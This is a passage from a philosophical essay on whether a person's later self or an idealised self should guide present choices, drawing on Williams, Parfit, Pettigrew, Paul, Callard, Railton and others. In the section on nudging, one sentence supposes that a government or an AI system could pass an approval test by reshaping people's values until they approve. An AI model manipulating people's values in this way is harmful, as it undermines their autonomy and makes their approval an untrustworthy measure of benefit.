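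This isn't a problem for realists, because the mother has changed which choice she prefers, not her view of which was better. It is harder for idealising subjectivists to explain. More facts and a more vivid imagination would presumably leave the mother's love for her child intact, so her idealised self at thirty would endorse having conceived at fourteen, but her idealised self at fourteen might well advise waiting. Idealising subjectivists therefore need to specify which of a person's selves to idealise, and neither more information nor more imagination settles that.

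### Success, attachment and regret

Bernard Williams gave the later standpoint a larger role. In "Moral Luck" (1976) he imagined a painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, who turns away from his family's claims on him to live and paint in Tahiti. The painter can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, so any justification comes afterwards. If he fails for lack of talent, he has nothing to set against what he did to his family. If an injury stops him on the way, he never finds out whether the project was worth it. Even if he succeeds, his family may have no reason to forgive him.

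Success is a stricter condition than gladness. A Gauguin who painted badly but fell in love in Tahiti might be glad he went, but Williams wouldn't count that as a vindication. Still, the successful painter judges his choice from within a life that the choice made possible, and partly by standards he acquired through painting. His verdict also doesn't help the man deciding whether to leave, who can predict what he would think if he succeeded but doesn't yet know whether he will.

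R. Jay Wallace, in *The View from Here* (2013), separates affirming a past decision from justifying it. He argues that someone who affirms her child's existence is committed to affirming whatever that existence depended on. The young mother therefore can't, all things considered, regret conceiving when she did, but her decision remains as unjustified as it was when she made it. Wallace treats the successful Gauguin the same way, so the painter's inability to regret leaving doesn't show that he was right to go.

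Wallace follows this thought to the conclusion that people attached to comfortable lives may be committed to affirming the injustices that made those lives possible. It seems to follow that a woman whose grandparents met as refugees must affirm the war that displaced them. That is hard to accept, because she might love her family and still sincerely wish, on balance, that the war had never happened, even though she wouldn't then have been born. Harman claims only that it can be reasonable to prefer the past that produced the people one loves, which is easier to defend.

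### The young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man who binds himself against a later self who may be perfectly lucid, unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected to lose his judgement. The man is a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age he does ask for her consent, though he told her as a young man that his ideals were essential to him and that, if he lost them, she should regard the man asking as someone else.

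Parfit thought that the wife might plausibly feel bound to the young man she promised, and that his older self couldn't release her. Whatever her duty is, the young man's precaution seems sensible from his point of view. He expects age and property to change him, and he has no reason to think that either makes people better judges of what landlords owe to peasants. The older man might call the same change growing up. As with the agnostic and her doctorate, the two selves disagree about whether the change corrupts or educates.

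The young man could have drafted his document more carefully. Suppose the older man learned that moneylenders would seize the land within a year and leave the peasants worse off. By the young man's own values, that would be a good reason to revoke the gift. He meant the document and the promise to guard against a change in his ideals, but they also prevent him from acting on new facts. He could have let his wife consent to revoking the gift if it would harm the peasants, and told her to ignore any argument about the comforts of owning an estate.

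### Giving every self a share

The young nobleman gives his later self no say, and in other cases that would be foolish. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer discusses Parfit's complaint that subjectivists can't explain why future reasons matter now. Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right about what people find intuitive, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation.

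*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018, a draft of the book he published in 2019) shows one way a later preference can count. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a theme park with terrifying rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it then. He should surely keep his money, because he will be ninety when he has to sit through the rides. His later preference counts because the trip will please or displease him at that age. This reason doesn't depend on his having better taste at ninety, or on his later preference having any authority over what he likes today.

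Pettigrew came to the subject through his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He had been unable to make it for over a decade, partly because he had seen friends' values change when they became parents. His solution is to treat a person as a group, and his later blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* describes him as a collective of selves with different values. Each self assigns every outcome a *utility*, a number for how much that self values it. For each outcome, the person multiplies each self's utility by the weight she gives that self and adds up the results. She then chooses based on these totals and her present beliefs about what is likely to happen.

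Suppose Rosa is deciding whether to move abroad. She would rather stay, but she expects that a few years in the new country would change her values to suit it. The table gives the value of each option to her present self and to the later self who would live with it.

| | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 4 | 9 |
| Staying | 8 | 7 |

If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, moving scores 4w + 9(1 − w), which is 9 − 5w. Staying scores 8w + 7(1 − w), which is 7 + w. So staying wins if w is greater than one third. With equal weights, staying wins by 7.5 to 6.5. If her present self's weight is only one quarter, moving wins by 7.75 to 7.25.

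These figures apply only if Rosa is sure she would adapt. If there is an even chance that she wouldn't, in which case her later self would value the move at only 4, the 9 in the table falls to an average of 6.5, and staying scores higher whatever the weights.

Only Rosa's present self can choose the weights when she makes the decision. If her present values determine the weights, they count as one set of values among several and also settle how much the others count. The young nobleman would give his middle-aged self a weight of zero, and the middle-aged man would probably give his younger self the same.

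Counting every year of a life equally would remove that advantage, but Phelps-Roper's past selves would then have outvoted her when she left Westboro, because she had held its values for most of her life. Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest and committed herself to physics. It would be strange to tell her to join a band because she had spent more years wanting to. Pettigrew still takes the claims of past selves seriously, and asks whether a person owes something to earlier selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from. He also considers giving less weight to more distant selves. If Rosa gives most weight to whichever self she currently is, her plans may reverse as she ages, and she might pay to arrange a move and pay again to cancel it. Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this way doesn't prove that someone is irrational.

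Another problem is that Rosa's 4 and her later self's 9 in the table may not be on the same scale. In standard decision theory, a person's choices between gambles determine her utilities only once a zero and a unit are chosen, and that choice is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rosa could triple every number in the later self's column without misrepresenting anyone's preferences, but staying would then win only if the present self's weight were above three fifths. The choice of zero also matters, because the self who would have moved and the self who would have stayed count as different people here, each with her own zero. If the zero for the one who moved were three points out, so that her 9 should have been a 6, staying would win at every weight.

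One proposal, the *zero-one rule*, is to give each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. This stipulates that the scales are comparable, so a self who cares passionately about everything gets the same range as one who hardly minds what happens. Another approach is to look for outcomes whose value stays the same throughout. If Rosa would feel the same about toothache and a good night's sleep after the move, she can use the difference in value between the two as a common unit. This method becomes less reliable the more of her values a choice would change.

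Even with the weights and scales in place, the sum doesn't give Rosa's later self what step 3 of the argument needs, which is the authority to declare Rosa's present attachment to home a mistake. It gives her only a share in the decision. A sum can combine tastes fairly, but applied to the nobleman it would also weigh his concern for the peasants against his later fondness for his estate, as if the only question were how much each of his selves cared.

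### When later is a sign of better

A later self's approval is a sign that a choice was better when whatever made the choice better also explains the approval. Harman was therefore right to trust her prediction about the paper. Working on it was the better way to spend the evening, and this was what would make her glad the next day. Her future gladness was good evidence that it was the better choice, but didn't make it so. Harman lists several things that would undermine such evidence: the gladness might be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Someone who has no inkling that one of these applies may reach a false conclusion, but she has reasoned well.

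It helps to ask what Harman would think after each choice. Had she gone to the film, she would presumably have wished the next day that she had worked on the paper, so both of her possible later selves favour working. The fourteen-year-old girl's possible later selves disagree, because each favours whatever she did. It is also possible for each later self to regret the choice she made. Pettigrew's Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until the book no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Her later self might be the better critic, but that wouldn't mean she shouldn't write the book, since she would acquire that judgement by writing it.

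Agreement between the possible later selves is therefore better evidence than the approval of one of them. Harman leaves open whether such agreement could still be misleading. If there are reasonable aversions as well as reasonable attachments, a person might reasonably regret the better choice if she made it, and be glad of the worse one if she made that instead.

What caused the change also matters. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments "nudge" people towards better choices without removing any options. Their test of a nudge was whether it left people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later raised. Some nudges lead to a transformative experience, one that changes a person's values, and she may then approve of the nudge only because it changed her.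 Anyone with enough influence over people's values, whether a government or an AI system, could pass the test by changing those values so that people approve. The advice of people who have already made a choice can have a similar flaw. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally rely on what parents tell her about parenthood, but considers the objection that the parents may be reporting their gladness that their own children exist.

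Phelps-Roper was glad to have left Westboro, but if she had stayed, she would probably have been glad of that too, so her possible later selves would have disagreed. The way she reached her later verdict supports it better. She hadn't forgotten how the church looked from inside, and the critics who moved her had appealed to consistency and to sympathy for the bereaved, which she could recognise as relevant while she was still a member. Leaving also separated her from most of her family, so her oldest attachments gave her a motive to stay.

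Drain could claim some of the same support, since he too remembered the other side and came to the church as a critic. If the church's message changed only his beliefs about hell, he and Phelps-Roper can argue about whether those beliefs are true. But if it also gave him new standards for judging sympathy, then when he arrived with a camera in 2000 he had no reason to defer to his later self, even if he could have predicted his conversion exactly.

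## Whether the better perspective must be reachable by reasoning

Phelps-Roper's critics could reason with her because contradictions already bothered her and she already felt something for the bereaved. A hypothetical member of her church, Amos, has never felt sorrow at a stranger's death. His views are consistent, and he would go on celebrating disasters even if he stopped believing in hell. No argument that starts from what he cares about would lead him to stop. Most outsiders think they see the matter better than he does. But if a perspective can overturn a person's evaluations only when that person could reason their way to it, the outsiders' perspective can't overturn his, and Amos is cruel but not mistaken.

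### What deliberation can reach

Bernard Williams, who devised the Gauguin example, thought that a person has no reasons beyond those he could reason his way to. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is false unless doing it would serve one of the person's motives, while on the external reading it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams argues that such claims are only ever true on the internal reading. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), he says more exactly that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". He counts loyalties, emotional reactions, habits of evaluation and long-term projects as motivations, and expects many of them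 to be unselfish.

Deliberation can correct mistakes of fact. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has none, even though his false belief would explain why he drank it. People can also have reasons they don't know about, if learning some fact closely relevant to what they are doing would motivate them.

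A person can also deliberate about how to fit two aims together, which of two conflicting aims matters more to him, or what would make an evening entertaining. Imagination can give him new desires and remove old ones, sometimes with other people's encouragement. Much of what happened to Phelps-Roper fits this description. When she responded to C.G.'s appeal to her imagination, she was deliberating in Williams's sense, so she could have had a reason to stay away from the funerals before she recognised it.

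Williams doesn't allow anyone to add prudence or morality from outside a person's own motivations. A man who needs medicine may have no interest in his health, and his indifference needn't rest on a false belief. If it would survive all his deliberation, Williams holds that he has no reason to take the medicine. Williams adds that we seldom know a case to be like this, and people who insist that the man has a reason may suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

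Williams thought sound deliberation should correct a person's factual beliefs but not his values, because every rational deliberator already has a general interest in being correctly informed. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, objects that Williams gives no argument for this interest, although he demands one from anybody who claims that every rational deliberator is committed to morality. Even if all rational people had this interest, that wouldn't show that sound deliberation requires knowing the facts, just as a desire among all rational people to look at great paintings wouldn't show that sound deliberation requires looking at one.

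Sobel accepts that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts, but he doubts that Williams has explained why. He finds more promise in Connie Rosati's proposal that a person's own concerns help to settle which idealisations count. What a person would want under some idealisation matters to her good only if she would care about it when reflecting in the best conditions she can normally attain. This prevents an alien standard from determining a person's good, but it also protects Amos, who might not care at all what a more sympathetic Amos would want.

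### Owen Wingrave and the cruel husband

Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family presses him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams supposes that the family would still claim there is a reason for him to enlist, even if they understood this about him.

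Williams asks how the family's claim could be true. If family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he enlisted. But the family's claim can't explain his enlisting by itself, because it has to be true even while Owen has no wish to enlist. He might enlist because he came to believe the claim, but in believing it he would acquire a motive, and so an internal reason.

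The case for external reasons therefore depends on how Owen comes to believe that he has a reason to enlist. A rousing speech from his family might persuade him, but a defender of external reasons wants him to acquire the belief and the motive because he is considering the matter rightly. Williams takes this to mean that Owen would have to deliberate correctly. But Owen has no motive from which this deliberation could start, and if he had one, his reason to enlist would have been internal from the beginning.

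Sobel thinks the demand for an explanation adds little to this argument. If a reason only has to be capable of moving a person somehow, radical brain surgery that made her want to count blades of grass would satisfy the demand. If it has to be capable of moving her through sound deliberation, the demand just restates Williams's conclusion. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines several newer arguments for Williams's view, including some based on how people reason with one another, and finds none sufficient.

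Owen's case also makes Williams's view look more attractive than it otherwise might, because few readers think that a family tradition gives anyone a reason to become a soldier. In the 1995 essay Williams took a harder case, a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care when told that he has a reason to be nicer to her. Nothing in his motives would lead him to change. Williams calls him selfish and brutal and agrees that it would be better if he were nicer, but won't say that he has a reason to be nicer. To say so suggests that the man is irrational, and Williams had already dismissed that suggestion as "bluff".

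The two cases have the same structure: other people make a demand on someone who isn't moved by it. A reader who sides with Owen but not with the husband probably thinks that kindness to one's wife matters and that a family's military tradition doesn't. Williams can share that judgement and express it by criticising the husband, so it doesn't refute him. But it suggests that our reactions to such cases depend more on what we think is valuable than on any general theory of reasons.

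The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) uses a more extreme case to explain why many philosophers want to say more about the husband. Hitler was wrong to order genocide, whatever his desires were. If an act is wrong only when the agent has a reason not to do it, then Hitler had a reason not to, which is hard to reconcile with the view that his reasons depended on his desires. Williams's treatment of the husband suggests that he would give up the link between wrongness and reasons, so that the husband can act horribly without having misjudged anything.

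Williams saw that this creates a difficulty about blame. In a passage quoted by the legal philosopher John Gardner, he observes that we may blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motive to care about her, which seems to imply that he had an external reason. Williams's solution was that blame can supply the missing motive. Queloz (2024) explains in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that the man may want the speaker's respect, so telling him that he has a reason to be kinder may give him a motive that makes the statement true, though it wasn't true when the speaker made it. If the husband reforms in this way, his new attitude replaces the old one without overturning it, because there was no reason that he had previously failed to see.

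### McDowell on conversion

In *Might there be external reasons?*, McDowell (1995) accepts that ethical considerations don't move some people. He points out that, on Williams's view, ethical reasons are therefore reasons only for people with "motivations to which ethical considerations speak, or can be made to speak". He replies to one step in the argument about Owen, the move from considering a matter rightly to deliberating correctly. McDowell follows Aristotle in thinking that people normally learn to see ethical matters rightly through their upbringing. Parents who teach a child not to torment the cat scold and praise until the child sees the cat's distress itself as a reason to stop. They don't derive the rule from what the child already wants.

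An adult who missed this training may need something more like a conversion, which changes his motives in a way that reasoning from them could not. McDowell asks why such a conversion couldn't let him see a reason he had all along. In McDowell's view, the cruel husband need not be irrational, since he may reason faultlessly from what he cares about and still fail to see what his wife's unhappiness gives him reason to do. So Williams's charge of bluff doesn't apply to McDowell, although it may apply to philosophers who call the husband irrational.

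Steve Drain, who converted to Westboro, could also claim to have discovered reasons he had been blind to, so much depends on the word "rightly". McDowell doesn't claim that every conversion improves how a person sees things, but he needs a way to tell which ones do, and he appeals to how a virtuous person would see things. Westboro, however, had its own idea of a virtuous person, which Amos fitted perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a complaint that such accounts may be trivial, because if a virtuous person is defined as someone who responds to the reasons there are, then every reason would move her by definition.

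Williams replied to McDowell in the same volume, arguing that a person's reasons depend partly on the ways in which he falls short of virtue. A temperate man can safely go to a party with plenty of wine, but a man who knows he can't control his drinking has good reason to stay at home. What a virtuous person would do is therefore a poor guide to what this man has reason to do. McDowell can answer that a virtuous person would take the man's weakness into account in judging what he should do. But that doesn't address Williams's underlying complaint. As Queloz quotes him, Williams thought that a claim about someone's reasons should be "a distinctive kind of statement about, distinctively, A", where A is the person in question. If McDowell is right, the claim that the husband has a reason to be kinder seems to describe only what kindness requires of any husband.

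Williams and McDowell disagree less than they first appear to. Williams admits that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and he welcomes this vagueness. He could count many of McDowell's conversions as deliberation, since a person who suddenly sees his wife's life through her eyes may be applying his imagination to feelings he already had. The dispute is about someone like Amos, whom deliberation wouldn't change even in this broad sense.

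McDowell assumes that there is a right way to see such a person's situation, whatever his motives are. This isn't quite realism about value as defined here, because McDowell compares values to colours, which are there to be perceived but can't be understood apart from how we perceive them. McDowell's view still requires that the wife matter independently of anything her husband could reason himself into. Williams assumes that nothing of this kind could give the husband a reason. Neither establishes his assumption by examining how people deliberate, because Amos would deliberate the same way whether or not there was something he had failed to see.

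An idealising subjectivist has trouble with both positions. If she follows Williams, an idealised self is what someone would become by reasoning well from his own motives, so an idealised Amos may still celebrate funerals. Michael Smith hoped that fully informed people would all converge on the same desires, but she can't assume that without argument. If she also allows conversions, Amos has many possible idealised selves, some gentle and some even harsher than he is. She must then say which conversions are improvements without appealing to facts about value that are independent of those selves' verdicts.

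### Choosing an experience one can't imagine

Reasoning can also fail to reach a perspective because a person can't imagine what it would be like to occupy it. L. A. Paul examined such cases in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is, which tasting durian rarely does. Paul calls an experience *transformative* only if it does both, and in her account the new knowledge brings about the personal change.

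Paul's best-known illustration is an offer from Dracula. You have one chance to become a vampire, and you can never change back. Your friend, who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting, accepted and is delighted. He says nobody can understand what being a vampire is like without becoming one, but he knows you well and is sure you'll be happy too. Paul notes that vampires have a reputation for manipulation, and that Dracula's bite may have twisted what they want.

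Having a first child raises the same problem in real life. Paul assumes that the prospective parents can have and afford a child and only have to decide whether they want one. Many people try to decide by comparing what their lives would be like with and without a child. Paul argues that they can't make this comparison, because being a parent depends so much on the bond with a child that descriptions don't convey what it is like. According to the Templeton Foundation, the philosopher Fiona Woollard similarly found it hard to explain what she had come to understand through pregnancy to people who had never been pregnant.

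Rosa's table put the value of moving abroad at 9 for her later self. On Paul's view, someone who has never had a child can't work out the corresponding number for parenthood by imagining it. Even if somebody told them the number, they would still have to choose between their present preferences and the ones that parenthood would give them. Their present preferences don't settle that choice, since having a child may change those preferences.

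Many philosophers replied to Paul that a woman deciding whether to have a child can estimate the value of parenthood without imagining it. Harman, for example, defended relying on what parents say, and Pettigrew suggested treating uncertainty about one's future utilities like any other uncertainty. Suppose that, among people much like her, 70 per cent value parenthood at 9 and 30 per cent at 3. Its expected value is then (0.7 × 9) + (0.3 × 3) = 7.2. Paul answers that she wanted to know what being a parent would be like for her, and that she can't learn this from such figures. Yet a patient with good evidence about how well an anaesthetic works can reasonably choose it without being able to imagine how it will feel. So being unable to imagine an experience doesn't by itself seem to make a rational choice impossible.

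The statistics help less with the personal change. Paul says that becoming a parent reshapes some people so that they welcome changes they hadn't expected. Their 9 therefore reflects values that the experience may have produced, and averaging more reports won't show whether those values should guide someone who doesn't yet have them. In 2006, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit told of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. His happiness doesn't answer his original worry, which was about becoming boring rather than miserable.

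In 2015 Elizabeth Barnes used a similar idea to defend the choice not to have a child. She argued that a woman who strongly prefers not to become the sort of person who values motherhood can rationally act on that preference, even if she would be content as a mother. Antti Kauppinen questioned whether such choices should depend on what an experience is like. Someone may want a child because she thinks raising one is worthwhile, whether or not she can imagine the sleepless nights. Paul can accept much of this, since her argument is about people who want to decide by imagining their future lives. But her argument then covers fewer decisions than the vampire story suggests.

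Paul proposes that such a person should decide according to whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. Curiosity can be a good reason to try something, but it doesn't favour experiences that improve people over those that damage them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out that going to war may leave one person kinder and another more callous. The callous veteran, unlike civilians, knows what combat is like, and he may think their pity for the enemy is naive. But it doesn't follow from his greater knowledge of combat that his callousness is something he learned there.

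This distinction matters because Paul attributes the change in values to new knowledge. If that is right, the later self has a good claim to authority. A woman who comes to value patience because she has learned what a frightened child needs resembles Sobel and his pineapple, since she can point to what she learned. But an experience may also change her through exhaustion, hormones or the wish to justify a choice she can't undo, and these changes might feel like discoveries too. The Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expectant parents before and after the birth to find out whether they feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned otherwise. If most do, that would support Paul's account of how the experience seems to parents, but it wouldn't show that what they learned explains their new values.

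The earlier self may also know something the later one has lost. The Marginalian (2017) quotes Paul's remark that a person may lack access at one time to self-knowledge she has at another. Paul uses it to explain why we can't see ahead, but it seems to apply to looking back as well. After two centuries, a vampire may have forgotten how it felt to find blood disgusting, and then he can't compare the two lives either.

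### Aspiration

A person can change greatly through a series of small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how a couple may get to know each other over coffee and then over dinner, with no single step transforming either of them. Decades later, they find that they couldn't have imagined such intimacy beforehand and that it has changed what they want from life. Each step made sense to them when they took it. But they didn't have coffee in order to become the people they are now, so their reasons for the individual steps don't show that they had a reason to make the whole change.

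In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who do take such steps for the sake of where they lead. Her standard example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to learn to love classical music. Long symphonies still bore her. If someone asks why she keeps listening, she may mention her grade, or the chocolate she has promised herself for staying awake. These reasons keep her going, but they don't explain what she is trying to do, because she would think she had failed if she got the grade and the chocolate and still heard only noise. She could say that great music is worth loving, but she knows she can't yet hear why.

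Callard calls this a *proleptic* reason, one that a person acts on while she grasps it only partly and expects to grasp it better later. She contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she already understands. A student who takes the class only for an easy grade would be ambitious in this sense. The blame Williams described is also proleptic, since it anticipates a reason the husband doesn't yet have. But his reason begins when he acquires a new motive, whereas Callard's student thinks the music was already worth loving before she enrolled and that she is gradually finding out why.

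Williams can say that the student has an internal reason to take the class, because she already wants to learn to love music and he counts projects and patterns of feeling among a person's motives. He has more difficulty with her own understanding of what she is doing, because she doesn't think her wish to love music is what makes it worth loving. Queloz's reading of Williams may help here. Queloz argues that a person's deliberation can express her motives without being about them, so the student can think simply that the music is worth the effort, even if this gives her a reason only because she has the motives she does.

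Paul's would-be vampire must make a single irreversible choice in ignorance, but the student can check as she goes. By November she may hear a theme return in a different key and find that this pleases her a little. That pleasure gives her some evidence about the value she is pursuing, which she can use to decide whether to continue. Some transformations don't allow this, because they aren't gradual in quite the way that coming to love music is. Becoming a parent is one example. A month looking after a niece might reveal something about parenthood, but it wouldn't include the bond that Paul thinks is essential.

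Callard gives the later self a kind of priority. The student's earlier self does the work, but what she does makes full sense only in light of the person she is trying to become. To some extent, the student defers to that later self. She listens to the symphony again because her teacher recommends it, and treats her boredom as a sign of what she can't yet hear rather than as a verdict on the piece. But she can't follow her later self's judgement in detail, because she doesn't know what it will be. She might end up loving Bach and finding Wagner absurd, or the other way round. She has to rely on her teacher and the little she has already heard. If she still hears nothing in the music after several years, she may reasonably conclude that music isn't for her, or that her teacher is a fraud.

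So aspiration supports working towards a value that a person already dimly sees more than it supports obeying whoever she will become. But aspiring to something doesn't guarantee that it has value. In 2009 Phelps-Roper took her pang for an error and deferred to the church, much as the music student trusts more experienced people over her own reactions. If she had tried to share the church's joy and succeeded, her later self would have been grateful for the effort. Callard can say that Phelps-Roper would have been aspiring to something without value, but an adviser could use this to guide her only if they could already tell that it had none.

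What a person starts or stops noticing along the way may help to distinguish the two cases. The student can still hear everything she could hear before, and more, while Phelps-Roper would have had to stop noticing that a stranger's death was sad. This test isn't conclusive, because some feelings, like the surgeon's squeamishness, are better lost. But having to stop noticing something gives a person a reason to be suspicious of a change before she knows how she will turn out.

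Amos has no such resource. He doesn't see even dimly that mourners matter, and he has no wish to see it that would make him uneasy about his own joy. Callard's account explains how someone can work towards a value from a very small beginning, but Amos lacks even that. Either, as McDowell would say, he has a reason to mourn that he can't reach by reasoning or aspiration, or he has no such reason and the rest of us can only hope that something changes him.

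## How an ideal adviser is constructed, and whether one mind could be one

Amos can't reason his way to a better perspective, but a philosopher can describe one for him by imagining a mind with more knowledge, a stronger imagination or more coherent desires than his, and asking what that mind would want. The answer depends on which improvements she makes, whether the mind is a version of Amos or someone else, and which of its attitudes she consults.

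### Five constructions

Roderick Firth's 1952 article describes an *ideal observer* who is no particular person. According to EPFL's reference page, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, is "omnipercipient" (able to imagine all those facts vividly), and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. On Firth's theory, calling an act wrong is roughly saying that any such observer would disapprove of it. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know which acts were wrong.

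A disinterested observer wouldn't share the love that makes Harman's young mother glad she didn't wait, so the observer's verdict wouldn't shift as she grew attached to her child. But Firth was defining moral terms, and it is less clear why a stranger's approval should settle what is good for Amos, however much the stranger knows. Theories of a person's own good therefore usually start from that person.

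In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed to define "good" as what it is rational to desire, and to call a desire rational if the person would have it after what he named *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, which doesn't require a therapist, the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind every available fact that could affect a particular desire, then sees what she still wants. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, quotes Brandt's list of what is available: whatever the science of her day accepts, whatever other publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Suppose a dog bit her when she was four and she has avoided dogs ever since. A single reminder that most dogs don't bite will probably do little, but her aversion may fade if she recalls this every time she sees a dog.

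Brandt's definition ties the relevant facts to the science of the day. A sailor with scurvy in 1500 couldn't have learned from that science that he lacked vitamin C, so on this definition fresh fruit might not have been good for him. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that this makes a person's good depend too much on when he lives.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turns an actual person, A, into A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, as well as how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids if he were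 in Lonnie's place, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie. Railton sums up a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids. Tad drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton attributes the difference to Tad's wants matching his interests, whether through knowledge or luck. Even if Lonnie had been convinced that milk was good for him, it would not have made him feel better.

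Unlike idealising subjectivism as defined here, Railton's theory holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that explain Lonnie-Plus's wish, such as the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes and the effects of various drinks. Railton compares the wish to a fully informed physicist's estimate of how likely a sample of uranium is to decay at a certain rate. If the chance is one in five, that explains why she would estimate one in five, but her estimate doesn't explain the chance. So Lonnie-Plus's wish indicates what is good for Lonnie but doesn't make it good, although the facts that do make it good include Lonnie's own psychology.

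In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing, he meant wanting to want. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't crave it doesn't value it in this sense. Lewis's ideal conditions require the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, but less knowledge than some other accounts do. To find out whether a quiet life is a value, we would imagine it in as much detail as we could and see whether we wanted to want it.

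Michael Smith's fully rational self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith takes most of this from Williams, but adds that deliberating correctly includes trying to make one's desires systematically justifiable, an idea Hills discusses in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*. Someone who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a stranger on a train might acquire a general concern for people's welfare because it makes sense of all three wishes. Smith applies the construction to more than a person's own good. Overton (1996) notes in a review of Smith's article "Internal Reasons" that Smith thinks we can replace talk of what is desirable for someone to do with talk of her reasons.

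| | Whose mind | What changes | What one reads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any otherwise normal observer | All nonmoral facts, vividly imagined; no personal stake | Approval or disapproval |
| Brandt | The person's own | Repeated, vivid attention to available facts | The desires she then has |
| Railton | The person's own | Complete knowledge; faultless choice of means | What she would want her actual self to want |
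| Lewis | Ours | Full imaginative acquaintance with the thing | Whether we would want to want it |
| Smith | The person's own | Relevant true beliefs; coherent desires | What she would want her actual self to do |

None of these constructions gives Amos sympathy directly. Firth's observer may have some, because he is otherwise normal and normal people feel something for the bereaved. But if Amos merely knew more and imagined things more vividly, he might pity the mourners, or he might enjoy their grief even more. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they need unappealing things to flourish. He would rather call cruelty morally bad than insist that it could never be good for anyone.

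### Advice and example

A person can go wrong by copying her idealised self's desires instead of following its advice. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) discusses a case that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A woman suffers a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her fully rational self would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walked over, she wouldn't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. Her rational self would therefore advise her to leave the court and calm down.

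Philosophers call the mistake in the simpler view the *conditional fallacy*. The mistake is to define something about a person by what would be true of her under a certain condition, when meeting that condition would change the thing being defined. Lonnie has good reason to find out why he feels ill, but Lonnie-Plus wants no more information for himself because he already has it all. If Lonnie's good were whatever Lonnie-Plus wanted for himself, learning anything could never be good for Lonnie. Railton avoids this by asking what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's place.

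The adviser's tolerance of weakness has a drawback. Philip Pettit and Smith conclude, in a passage Tubert quotes, that the player has "no reason at all to walk over and shake her opponent's hand". That seems too strong. Leaving may be the best she can do, but she might well regret afterwards that she couldn't be gracious, and it is hard to say what she would be regretting if she had no reason to shake hands.

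An adviser also needs to know which parts of a person's psychology to take as given. Irina's craving for pickles may give her a reason to eat some, so the adviser should respect it. But the adviser shouldn't respect the desire of Williams's drinker to drink a glass of petrol that he mistakes for gin. Tubert separates desires that depend on other desires from those that don't. The drinker wants what is in the glass only because he wants gin, so the adviser can criticise that desire by pointing out that the petrol won't satisfy the other. If Irina's craving doesn't depend on another desire, the adviser has no such basis for criticising it and must treat it as one of her circumstances.

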